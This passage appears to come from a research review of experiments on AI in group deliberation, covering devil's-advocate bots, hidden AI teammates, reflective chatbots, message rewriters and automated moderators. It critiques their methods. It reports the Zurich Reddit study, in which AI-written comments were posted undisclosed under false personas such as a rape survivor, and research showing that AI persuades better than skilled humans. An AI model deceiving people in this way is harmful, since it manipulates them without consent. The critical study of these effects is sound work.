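The private channel made juniors feel less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. The averages and standard deviations for psychological safety in the middle column match those in the 2025 paper exactly, so the column appears to cover the same 12 groups rather than a second test of counterarguments. The "No AI" column combines two sets of juniors. According to the 2025 paper, those who later received counterarguments started at 3.67 for psychological safety, so their score rose slightly, although the table seems to show a fall. The other 12 must have started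 at about 4.83, so their drop to 3.17 was larger than it looks in the table.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the private channel increased juniors' participation but reduced their psychological safety. The evidence for more participation is weak, because juniors sent no more messages than before and the increase in characters typed was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for reduced psychological safety is better, though it comes from only 12 juniors.

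The interviews suggest why the channel backfired. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition if the AI put it forward, and felt intimidated when it didn't. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had more to do, since they had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and then wait up to eight turns for it to speak. They reported more mental effort and time pressure than without the AI, although neither increase was large.

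Hiding the source of an objection can also remove the reason to believe it. If Piotr used a channel like this, the AI could suggest that Northside might not finish the job, but it couldn't honestly say that it had hired Northside and watched the firm leave. Starting the message with "one of you has hired them before" would make the objection more credible, but in a group of four it would also come close to naming him.

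Final choices matched what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say the counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. Even a change would have been hard to interpret, because each task offered a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise, with no correct answer among them. These studies show that a polite devil's advocate can make people happier with a decision it has barely affected, and an organisation could easily mistake that satisfaction for better decision-making.

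### Supportive and contrarian teammates

ArgumentBot and the devil's advocate spoke up only occasionally. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had AI teammates take part throughout and hid that they were AI. The 905 participants worked in groups of three, in which none, one or two members were AI. Everyone used the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the AI wrote short, informal messages with occasional spelling mistakes.

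Each group had one of three tasks. Some ranked twelve items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in the Canadian winter, a classic exercise with an expert answer. Others considered whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or developed a film plot. People did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes, then did it alone again, so the experiment measured the discussion's effect on each person's own response rather than a joint decision.

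The supportive AI praised ideas, asked for input and disagreed gently. The contrarian AI challenged suggestions and interrupted any consensus. It was also instructed to be blunt and mildly dismissive, with remarks such as "whatever" and "idc" ("I don't care"). Because its dissent was rude, the experiment can't show what effect the same objections would have had if the AI had put them politely.

Few people noticed anything. They identified 31% of the AI teammates as AI, but also said the same of 28% of the humans.

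Yan and colleagues report that contrarian teammates made discussions worse and supportive ones made them better. Their estimate of the contrarian's effect on discussion quality, −0.86 standard deviations, is for the film plot alone. The next table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people on each task, also in standard deviations.

| Task | Discussion quality, supportive AI | Discussion quality, contrarian AI | Improvement in own answers, supportive AI | Improvement in own answers, contrarian AI |
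|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | +0.59 | −0.86 | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Self-driving car | +0.66 | −0.12 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Winter survival | +0.73 | −0.04 | +0.39 | +0.85 |

One contrarian seriously harmed groups' work on the creative task, a film plot, but hardly affected their work on the other two. This pattern may be partly chance. The difference between the film plot and the survival exercise narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.059), and the difference between the film plot and the car dilemma missed it more clearly (p = 0.16). Members' ratings of psychological safety followed a similar pattern, falling by 0.67 standard deviations on the film plot, 0.31 on the survival exercise and 0.07 on the car dilemma. Satisfaction didn't change significantly in any condition.

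Two researchers rated the quality of the discussions without knowing which groups included an AI, and their ratings agreed closely. Since the members didn't rate their own discussions, they couldn't have given high scores because they had enjoyed them. However, the scoring guide favours friendliness. A discussion gets the lowest mark for engagement if members ignore or dismiss ideas, and the highest mark for progress if it ends in a clear, well-reasoned consensus. The contrarian AI had instructions to dismiss ideas and prevent consensus. Since the raters read the whole transcript, the AI's own messages could lower the score even if the two humans reasoned as well as ever, and a supportive AI's questions could raise it.

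Rankings in the survival exercise can be scored against an outside standard. The supportive AI produced the best-rated discussions, but people who had worked with the contrarian AI improved their rankings the most. They improved significantly more than people in all-human groups, but their advantage over people who had worked with the supportive AI (0.46) was not significant after correction, so it is too early to say that dissent taught people more than encouragement did.

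Some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prior knowledge of the expert ranking rather than from either style. The ranking comes from a 1987 textbook, and a language model has probably seen it or something like it in training. People improved more in every condition with an AI, including groups with two supportive AIs, than in the all-human groups. If disagreement were the main cause, two contrarians should have helped at least as much as one, but the estimated gain with two was about half as large (0.43 against 0.85).

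A follow-up would be more informative if the AI raised the same objections politely in some groups and rudely in others, the task had an answer that no model could have memorised, and the raters scored only what the humans wrote. Until then, the supportive persona's good results also need some caution, because a teammate who praises every idea may just be sycophantic.

### Does it matter whether people know?

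Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone can't solve the problem of hidden influence, since the personas' effects remained after adjustment for how well people had spotted the AI. But their experiment didn't test disclosure, because no group knew for certain whether a teammate was a bot, and guessing that is different from being told.

ArgumentBot's second experiment tested the effect of labelling a moderator as AI by changing only the label. Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions, and they conclude that designers can be open about using AI without losing the benefit. This is encouraging for anyone who has to comply with transparency rules such as those in the EU's AI Act, but the result is less precise than the conclusion suggests. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, puts the label's change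 to a moderator's effect on arguments between −0.20 and +0.04 standard deviations. Without the label, the moderator's whole effect was 0.23, so disclosure may have removed none of the benefit or most of it.

Other evidence on labels comes from people who read messages alone. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI.

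This is hard to reconcile with the seniors who ignored a counterargument because an AI had made it, but differences between the situations may explain it. A reader who encounters an opposing message alone loses nothing by considering it, and may find it less irritating from a machine than from a political opponent. The seniors needed to finish a task, shared a view and had authority over the only human who disagreed. Knowing that the counterargument came from an AI gave them a convenient reason to move on. An experiment could test this explanation by labeling a devil's advocate's messages as human or AI in groups with and without a hierarchy.

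### How persuasive can an AI be?

The best-known case of undisclosed AI in a public discussion was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there. Some accounts falsely claimed to be people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some replies were also tailored to the AI's guesses about a user's age, gender and politics.

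The researchers said the study could not have worked if people had known about it, and that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them. The moderators replied that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and that its users had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Yan and colleagues also deceived people, but their participants had signed up for a study, were paid and learned the truth at the end. The Reddit users had none of those protections, including any who confided in a supposed rape survivor.

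The ethical problem also makes the Reddit study's result hard to interpret. An early draft reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, though the team decided not to publish after the public criticism. A comment from an invented survivor offers false evidence along with its argument, and a reader who changes their mind may be responding to that evidence, so the result can't show how persuasive an honest AI would have been. The forum's users also didn't have to reach a decision together. Other people could read and join each thread, but success meant changing one person's mind.

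Controlled experiments give better evidence of how persuasive an AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This was true even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

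The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply, and how quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts did equally well. This matters for conversational norms because a limit on length and speed is one of the easiest rules to give an AI. ArgumentBot already followed such a rule by sending three short messages in ten minutes, but the summariser in the charity experiment wrote more words than the three members combined.

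Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between an AI and one person, so their figures can't be applied directly to a committee. Other members might weaken the AI's influence by pointing out a bad argument that one person would have missed. They might also strengthen it, since a member whom the AI has convinced can repeat its argument with a human's credibility. In the roofing chat, a fluent argument for the other firm might not persuade Ruth and Jo but might persuade Omar, who could then repeat it to them as a neighbour.

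## Does private AI help for each participant improve the discussion they share?

An AI can influence a group without posting in its chat, by helping members individually before they meet or while they type. The private assistants in the hiring experiment commented on a discussion as it happened, whereas the systems below try to change what each person contributes. In the best test so far, Li and colleagues had a chatbot question people about their own views just before a group discussion. Those discussions scored somewhat higher for quality, but the model that asked the questions also assigned the scores.

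### Seven minutes of questions

The experiment had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public places.

Participants read a neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities: talking to the chatbot, writing down their thoughts or watching an unrelated video. Finally, they discussed the policy for ten minutes, without AI, in a text chat with two other people who had done the same activity.

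The chatbot and the writing task used the same three questions: what the participant's view was and the main reason for it; what they knew about the policy, didn't know and were assuming; and how someone who disagreed might reason about it. The writers saw these as a list, while the chatbot worked them into a conversation. Its instructions were to keep to two or three sentences at a time, not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to avoid repeatedly asking "why". It could ask how the policy would work in practice, to help people notice what they were assuming. In the last two minutes, it helped the person sum up.

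Li and colleagues call this style non-directive, meaning that the questioner doesn't lead the person towards a conclusion. But the chatbot's instructions also allowed it to introduce one competing consideration itself, as long as it didn't raise a series of objections. In a published transcript, it told an opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might see quickly identifying suspects in a crowd as a necessary trade-off for public safety. It then asked how such a supporter would think about privacy. The chatbot attributed the argument to an imagined supporter, but the participant hadn't thought of it unaided.

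### Better discussions, mostly between people who disagreed

Li and colleagues scored every relevant message with the Discourse Quality Index and averaged the scores for each group. The table gives the differences between conditions as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | Like-minded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
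| Writing against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The chatbot groups scored 0.23 points higher than the video groups on a scale that runs to about 15. That is roughly equivalent to one message in four earning an extra point, for instance by explaining how a reason supports a proposal instead of just mentioning the reason. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. People sent about nine messages each in every condition, so the chatbot's advantage didn't come from making them send more messages.

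Writing answers to a list of good questions made no detectable difference, so the questions alone were apparently not enough. The chatbot also followed up on answers, sometimes supplied an opposing argument and finished with a summary. The experiment can't show which of these helped.

It is also unclear which aspects of the discussions improved. Respect for counterarguments contributed 0.08 of the 0.23 points, justification 0.06 and constructive politics 0.05, but none of these differences from the video condition was significant on its own. Only one of the 21 comparisons across the index's seven dimensions passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about as many as would pass by chance. In that comparison, chatbot groups justified their views better than writing groups.

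The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members held opposing views, perhaps because thinking through an opponent's reasons is more useful when the group includes an opponent. But only 88 groups across all three conditions were like-minded, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in benefit between the two kinds of group runs from −0.1 to +0.6 points. The chatbot may therefore have helped both kinds equally.

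Like-minded groups had worse discussions in every condition, and their members became more extreme. Their average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest views). The rise was slightly smaller in chatbot groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Spending seven minutes imagining an opponent did not clearly make up for the lack of one in the group.

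### What people believed before and after

People who had written alone held slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video (d = 0.14). This fits Mercier and Sperber's account of solitary reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.041, and this was one of 18 survey comparisons at this stage, which Li and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. The difference had disappeared by the end of the group discussion.

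Writing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the policy (d = −0.20), and this lasted through the discussion but did not improve it. The writers may just have been more honest, since 42% of them admitted gaps in their knowledge of the policy, compared with 22% of those who talked to the chatbot.

After talking to the chatbot, people reported understanding the other side's reasons better than either comparison group did (d = 0.16 and 0.17). They also felt more empathy for opponents than the writing group did, but not clearly more than the video group. Most of these differences were no longer significant after the discussion, and Li and colleagues suggest that talking to real people helped the comparison groups catch up. But the estimated advantage in understanding fell only to 0.13 against both groups, and the estimated advantage in empathy over the video group rose from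 0.07 to 0.14. It may be that the effects lasted but the experiment was too small to confirm them.

The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds about the policy:

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Average change during the seven minutes (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

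Even after an unrelated video, 17% of people gave a different answer, so much of this change is noise. The chatbot groups changed their answers more before the discussion and less during it (0.55 points, compared with 0.70 in the video groups), and the total change was about the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

Equal totals are weak evidence for that conclusion because they measure how far people's views moved but not in which direction. If the chatbot moved someone from 4 to 5 and an ordinary discussion would have moved them to 3, both changes would count as one point. Two other results are more reassuring. The average direction of change didn't differ between conditions, which it would have if the chatbot had pushed everyone the same way. Views also didn't become more extreme in any condition, which suggests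 that the chatbot didn't strengthen what each person already believed.

Only about 130 people discussed each policy in each condition, so Li and colleagues could have missed a slight influence from the chatbot on opinions about one of the policies. The influence might also be larger with another model or policy. The chatbot chose which opposing argument to introduce, and did so in private, where no other member could object. In the video groups, more of the change happened in front of people who could respond.

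Most participants rated the chatbot as neutral, but people aren't good judges of neutrality. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which participants thought a chatbot that validated their views was unbiased and one that disagreed with them was biased, although both were equally slanted.

### The same model marked the discussions

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, both powered the chatbot and scored the transcripts. The scoring model received only the group's messages, so it couldn't have deliberately favoured the chatbot groups. But Riedl and colleagues found that people pick up an AI's vocabulary, and people may pick up its habits of argument too. If Gemma tends both to write balanced sentences and to score them highly, those groups' scores could rise without any improvement that a human reader would notice.

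On the index, a message scores 0 for respect toward counterarguments if it ignores opposing arguments and 2 if it acknowledges them neutrally. One extra message in 25 with a phrase like "I see the benefits, but" would be enough to produce the whole gain on that dimension. People may write such a phrase because they have considered the other side, or only because they learned it from the chatbot seven minutes earlier.

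Li and colleagues had Gemma score every message three times. Its group averages were nearly identical each time, which shows that the scoring was consistent but not that it was right. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, rescore all the messages, and its group averages had a correlation of 0.88 with Gemma's. At that correlation, one model's scores leave about 23% of the variation between groups in the other's unexplained, while the chatbot's effect accounts for only about 2%. The two sets of scores could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the chatbot helped. Li and colleagues could settle this by recalculating the effect from Gemini's scores, but they report only how closely the two models' scores agreed.

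For the third check, three people scored each of 108 messages. Their combined scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, and the totals were within one point for 48% of the relevant messages. Agreement was good on justification (0.74) but weaker on respect for counterarguments (0.49), the dimension that contributed most to the gain. The sample had only 36 messages from each condition, too few to show whether human coders would have found the same effect. A later section discusses how far researchers can trust language models as judges in general.

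Even a perfect score would not show whether the groups decided better, because they had no decision to make and the policies have no agreed right answer. A question such as "What do you know about Northside yourself?" might have reminded Piotr of the unfinished job before the tenants' chat began. But Li and colleagues gave everyone the same briefing, so they couldn't test whether reflection helps people share what only they know. A study could test this by running the chatbot before a hidden profile task.

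Everyone in a group had done the same activity beforehand, whereas some members of a real committee would skip the chatbot. Li and colleagues point out that one well-prepared person might raise the standard for the others, but nobody knows yet whether that happens.

### Rewriting messages in an argument about guns

An AI can also help people while they talk. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,574 Americans discussed gun laws online in October 2022. Each pair included one person who wanted stricter laws and one who did not. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

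On every other turn, if that person's message was longer than four words, the assistant held it back and offered three ways to rephrase it. One restated the partner's point, another affirmed that it was legitimate to hold a different opinion, and the third just made the message more polite. If someone wrote that background checks don't stop criminals, the affirming version might open with "I can see you care a lot about this issue" and then make the same point. The person could send any of the three, edit one or keep the original. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

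The assistant mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. Partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt "heard and understood" if the assistant had suggested rewrites to the user at least once. The people with the assistant gave no higher ratings, which is unsurprising, since nobody was rewriting the messages they received.

Both people became more willing to respect and listen to opponents on gun regulation in general, an attitude that Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. For partners, the increase was about 2.5 points overall and about 6 points in conversations long enough for four rounds of suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that long, and the comparison assumes that the suggestions did not affect who stayed.

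Opinions about gun laws changed no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had expected this and consider it reassuring, because it suggests that an AI can improve a conversation without pushing either side's position. They also report that the rephrasings changed the tone of messages but not their topics. That check was fairly coarse, since a message that went from demanding a ban on certain rifles to supporting "some limits" would still be about the same topic.

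People can also feel understood without being understood. A restatement normally shows that the speaker has listened, but here GPT-3 had written it. Still, senders had to read and choose the restatement, and they too became more open to opponents, so the exercise may have made some of them listen. Researchers could test whether understanding improved by asking each person to describe their partner's position and having the partner rate its accuracy.

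When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted, perhaps because one short conversation is unlikely to change people for that long. A group would therefore probably need the assistant at every meeting.

Later researchers have tested message suggestions in group conversations instead of pairs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports that these suggestions can make people's networks less divided by opinion. In one condition, GPT-4o had nearly the opposite instructions from Argyle's assistant. It suggested messages that expressed the person's stance strongly, even if that was divisive, and did not seek compromise. A designer can use the same tool to soften or sharpen a disagreement, so results for one set of instructions don't apply to another.

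### Can questions moderate extreme views?

In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez (2025) tested a chatbot that came closer to only asking questions than the one Li and colleagues used. It prompted people to set out the arguments for their own position, which Enríquez calls Socratic dialogue. According to the later paper by Enríquez and colleagues, it added no outside information. The two preregistered experiments had 5,000 participants and ran on deliberation.io, a platform for deliberation research.

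In the first experiment, participants considered whether mental illness should affect people's right to buy guns. Those who talked to the Socratic chatbot moved away from extreme positions more than those in the comparison groups, who wrote about their views alone, used an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or used one that only corrected their grammar. The grammar group served as a control for merely using an AI, which wasn't enough to produce the same shift.

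The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID, compared the Socratic chatbot with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which is better evidence than a changed survey answer alone. The effect was largest for abortion. A month later, only some of the effects had lasted, and people showed little sign of having become more moderate on other issues.

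Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts suggests that asking people to argue for what they already believed worked because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved, even though the exercise might have been expected to harden their views. This is surprising because better arguments were the original aim. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), a trial registration that closely matches the first experiment, lists the thoughtfulness of people's arguments first among its main outcomes. However, the transcripts don't establish how the chatbot worked, because people who were already becoming more moderate may also have mentioned other perspectives more.

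Views moderated mainly among participants who began with little confidence in them, were easily swayed by cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. These participants may have had the most left to think through, but they may also be the easiest to lead. Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as with the alternatives, but people may not notice when they are being gently led.

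Moderation also may not be an improvement, since moving towards the middle makes a person's view worse if the extreme position is right. Participants evaluated prepared comments rather than talking to a live group, so these experiments show how questioning affected people's beliefs, but not whether it improved a discussion.

The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes how the team used the platform outside the laboratory, in public deliberations on AI in education held in Washington, D.C. People first consider the topic alone, then talk to a chatbot that prompts reflection, and only then see how other people's opinions are distributed.

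### Asking or supplying reasons?

A private chatbot could tell people the best arguments on the other side instead of asking them questions. None of these experiments compared discussions in groups whose chatbot only asked questions with discussions in groups whose chatbot mainly argued. The available evidence comes from people talking to a chatbot alone.

In those settings, supplying arguments changes people's opinions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first, AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

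Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a chatbot's arguments have different effects when it also listens. The chatbots argued against views that participants held strongly, and the 1,035 participants knew they were talking to an AI. Arguing made views less extreme than a pleasant non-political chat did, whether or not the chatbot showed any interest in the person's reasons. When it also acknowledged their position and asked questions, people felt warmer towards human opponents, recognised more limits to their own knowledge and were more willing to talk to someone who disagreed. The last effect seems the most useful for someone about to join a group discussion. But the chatbot that asked questions also argued, so the experiment can't show what questions alone would have done.

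*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied summaries) compared the two norms by changing who had to come up with the opposing case. In the study, 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot that took the other side and 58 in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot's objections moved further towards the other side than people who had to argue against their own view (d = 0.20), and the gap between their feelings about the two sides narrowed more (d = 0.21).

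The comparison is confounded, although it seems to favor supplying reasons. Participants who argued against their own view did so with a chatbot that defended it, so they heard new arguments for what they already believed. This may be why they understood the other side less well afterwards than people who had made the same case in an essay (d = 0.53). A collaborative chatbot harmed this understanding less than an adversarial one.

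Zhu and colleagues also found that people who had argued against themselves with a chatbot became better at taking other people's perspectives over the following two weeks. This finding is tentative because they had not planned the analysis and the comparison included only ten people from the essay condition. Overall, the chatbot conditions did not reduce hostility between the two sides significantly more than the essays did.

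Groups have another reason to prefer questions. If one model privately gives all four tenants the same warning about scaffolding, three of them may repeat it in the chat and appear to have spotted the problem independently. Enríquez and colleagues list correlation neglect, the economists' term for treating such repeated information as independent, among the obstacles to good deliberation. Private briefings from the same model would also add to the shared facts that already dominate discussions, whereas a question can bring out what only Piotr knows.

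A chatbot's questions can't help when nobody in the group knows the missing argument, which probably happens most in like-minded groups. Li and colleagues found no benefit from reflection in such groups. The obvious next experiment is to give half of them the questioning chatbot and the other half one that also presents the strongest opposing case. Human coders would then score the discussions without knowing which chatbot each group used.

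## Can AI support deliberation among thousands of people?

A million people can't hold one conversation, even though a chatbot can question each of them separately. Even with 1,000 participants, giving each person two minutes to speak would take more than 33 hours, and everyone would spend nearly all of that time listening. To avoid this, some designers divide people into many small live groups that follow the same agenda. Others collect short written statements from people who never meet, and use software to find statements that opposing camps both accept.

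### A moderator made mostly of rules

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, the source of the private nudges described earlier, uses small live groups. Its designers wanted to run Deliberative Polls without human moderators. Alice Siu, one of the organisers, told Stanford HAI that the dream was to have "hundreds of thousands of groups all deliberating at the same time", and that training thousands of moderators would be too hard.

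In the sessions Gelauff and colleagues describe, each video room usually holds 8 to 15 people. Turns in the speaking queue last up to 45 seconds, and other members can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. The organisers vet arguments for and against each proposal beforehand, and the screen lists them next to the video while the group discusses that proposal. Any member can call a private vote on moving to the next proposal, and the group moves on if at least two members, and more than half of those who respond, vote in favour. In the last 15 minutes, members usually write, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts.

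AI does only some of this work:

| Task | How the platform does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next speaker | Fixed rule: the first person in the queue |
| Ending a discussion that runs over | Fixed rule: at 120% of the planned time, or 100% for the last proposal |
| Deciding when to nudge | Fixed rule: after 20 seconds of silence in the room, or about three minutes without a turn from one person |
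| Choosing an argument to suggest | AI tracks which of the listed arguments the group has discussed least |
| Dealing with abuse | AI and a word list flag it, members vote on it, and a human supervisor decides what to do |
| Combining questions from all the rooms | AI groups similar questions and can write one to represent each group |

The nudges are prepared sentences with a blank for a name or one of the listed arguments, so no language model writes messages to a live group. Suggesting an argument still intervenes in the content of the discussion, even when the argument is already on everyone's screen, so whoever writes the list of arguments can influence every room at once.

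Early tests also led the designers to choose a visible queue over a weighted one that shared speaking time slightly more equally but was harder to understand. A rule that people can see and predict may be worth a small loss of equality.

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. Its largest event, a 2022 forum for Meta on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries, who spent about 2.4 hours on average in discussion. Each participant still talked with only a few others at a time, because the platform accommodates more people by adding rooms. An argument that persuades people in one room reaches the other rooms only if someone turns it into a question for the experts.

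### Does software do as well as a human moderator?

The most informative comparison comes from a "citizens' parliament" held in Finland in November 2023. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part (*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, 2024). The participants discussed four proposals from citizens: a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, the legalisation of cannabis, and two changes to fuel taxes.

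The organisers randomly assigned 237 people to the Stanford platform, 234 to online groups with a human moderator and 200 to groups that met in a hotel with a human moderator. Everyone received the same briefing and could question experts. Across all three conditions, average support for the drug-room trial rose from 5.5 to 6.2 out of 10. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 3.7 to 5.5.

Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that the form of moderation did not affect the outcome. They report that in all three conditions people learned about the issues, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The size of the changes differed slightly between conditions.

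This is good evidence that an organiser can replace these moderators with software without changing the results much, but weaker evidence that the software moderates well. The briefing and the experts may have caused most of the change in opinion, and if so, even a poor moderator would have left it intact. The human moderators also had instructions to intervene only when the discussion stalled or when someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful. A skilled facilitator who asked about weak arguments might have done better than either these moderators or the software. Two groups can also reach the same average opinion for different reasons, which we could learn only by reading the transcripts.

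The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 10-point scale, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two online conditions would extend about 0.45 points either side of the estimate, compared with an average shift of 0.7 points on the drug-room question. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues' earlier summary of the experiment, *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, lists "no difference" between the conditions as a hypothesis. A non-significant result can't confirm that hypothesis. To support it, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes differences that large.

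Reul and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on agricultural policy in Nepal, using an audio-only version of the platform. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the Finnish findings mostly held there, despite more technical difficulties. But a software fault stopped the platform from displaying nudges between February 2025 and February 2026. The Nepalese groups met in May 2025, so they had the queue, the time limits and the agenda, but no prompts to quiet members. If opinions still changed as they did with human moderators, nudges probably aren't essential to that result, though they may affect who speaks.

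The platform also hosted about a dozen large events during the months of the fault, and Gelauff and colleagues could compare participation in those events with participation in earlier ones. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised test because topics and participants differed, but it would show whether discussions became noticeably less equal without nudges.

### Effects a year later

Opinions that change over a weekend can change back, so Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, questioned participants again a year after an event on climate and energy. In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed the subject on the platform, while another 661 people from the same survey panel only filled in the questionnaires.

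The average answer among those who deliberated changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to at least 55%. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

In October 2022, Fishkin and colleagues asked people who had deliberated and a comparison group which party they wanted to control Congress. Deliberation had no strong overall effect on people's answers, but it seemed to tie those answers more closely to their views on climate. Compared with the comparison group, deliberators were 10% more likely to want Democratic control if they considered climate the most important issue, and 23% less likely if they did not consider it important. There was no such pattern for views on crime and democracy, which the event had not covered.

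Fishkin and colleagues see this as evidence that deliberation helps people vote according to their considered views. But people rated the importance of climate after the deliberation, which could have changed their ratings. If the deliberation persuaded some Democrats that climate mattered more, they would leave the "not important" category, and support for Democrats in that group would fall even if nobody had changed their vote. The analysis adjusts for party and initial views on climate, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

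The study also can't show how much the automated moderator contributed, because the comparison group had no discussion, briefing or experts. The platform couldn't suggest neglected arguments in 2021, as its designers added that feature in May 2022. The result is therefore better evidence for the combined effect of a well-organised weekend of discussion, briefing and experts than for the effect of any particular use of AI.

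### Does deliberation change who agrees with whom?

The average opinion doesn't show whether people changed their positions relative to one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl rate a proposal 8, 5 and 2. If their ratings become 7, 5 and 3, they have moved closer together, but Ana still likes it most and Carl still likes it least. If the ratings instead become 5, 7 and 3, Ben now likes it more than Ana does. The average is 5 in all three cases.

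Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this reshuffling with a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In the first case, all three pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 1/3. For two forums held for Meta on the Stanford platform, Goyal and colleagues compared people who had deliberated with people who had only answered the surveys. The percentages of reversed pairs below follow from their median values of τ.

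| Forum | τ, deliberated | τ, surveys only | Reversed pairs, deliberated | Reversed pairs, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual worlds | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023, generative AI | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

About a third of pairs changed order even without deliberation, since people rarely give the same answers twice. Deliberation raised that share by only two or three percentage points. Pairs changed order more often with deliberation on 69 of 71 questions in the first forum and 41 of 44 in the second. However, the same people answered all the questions in each forum, so the results for different questions are not independent.

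Extra reshuffling means that people's views didn't all shift in the same direction by the same amount. Goyal and colleagues suggest it may reflect genuine reconsideration. It could also arise if people in each room moved towards whatever view happened to dominate there, because the views of people in different rooms would then change position relative to one another.

Deliberation didn't always reduce disagreement either. Among people who deliberated in the 2022 forum, disagreement grew on 28 questions and shrank on 43. Among those who only answered the surveys, it shrank on all but two.

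To investigate what moved opinions, Goyal and colleagues used GPT models to score 6,232 statements from 116 discussions at a 2021 event for American colleges and universities. In groups where speakers expressed more support for a proposal, members moved further towards it, including those who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when statements were better justified, but not when they were more novel.

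Goyal and colleagues conclude that people selectively adopted well-reasoned arguments, but their justification score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a moving anecdote can support a bad argument. The study was also observational, so the briefing or the experts could have influenced both what people said and how their opinions changed. The lack of a link with novelty doesn't contradict the hidden profile experiments, where groups need new facts to find the right answer. In this study, everyone had the same briefing, and nobody checked whether opinions had become more accurate.

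### How Polis finds statements that opposing camps accept

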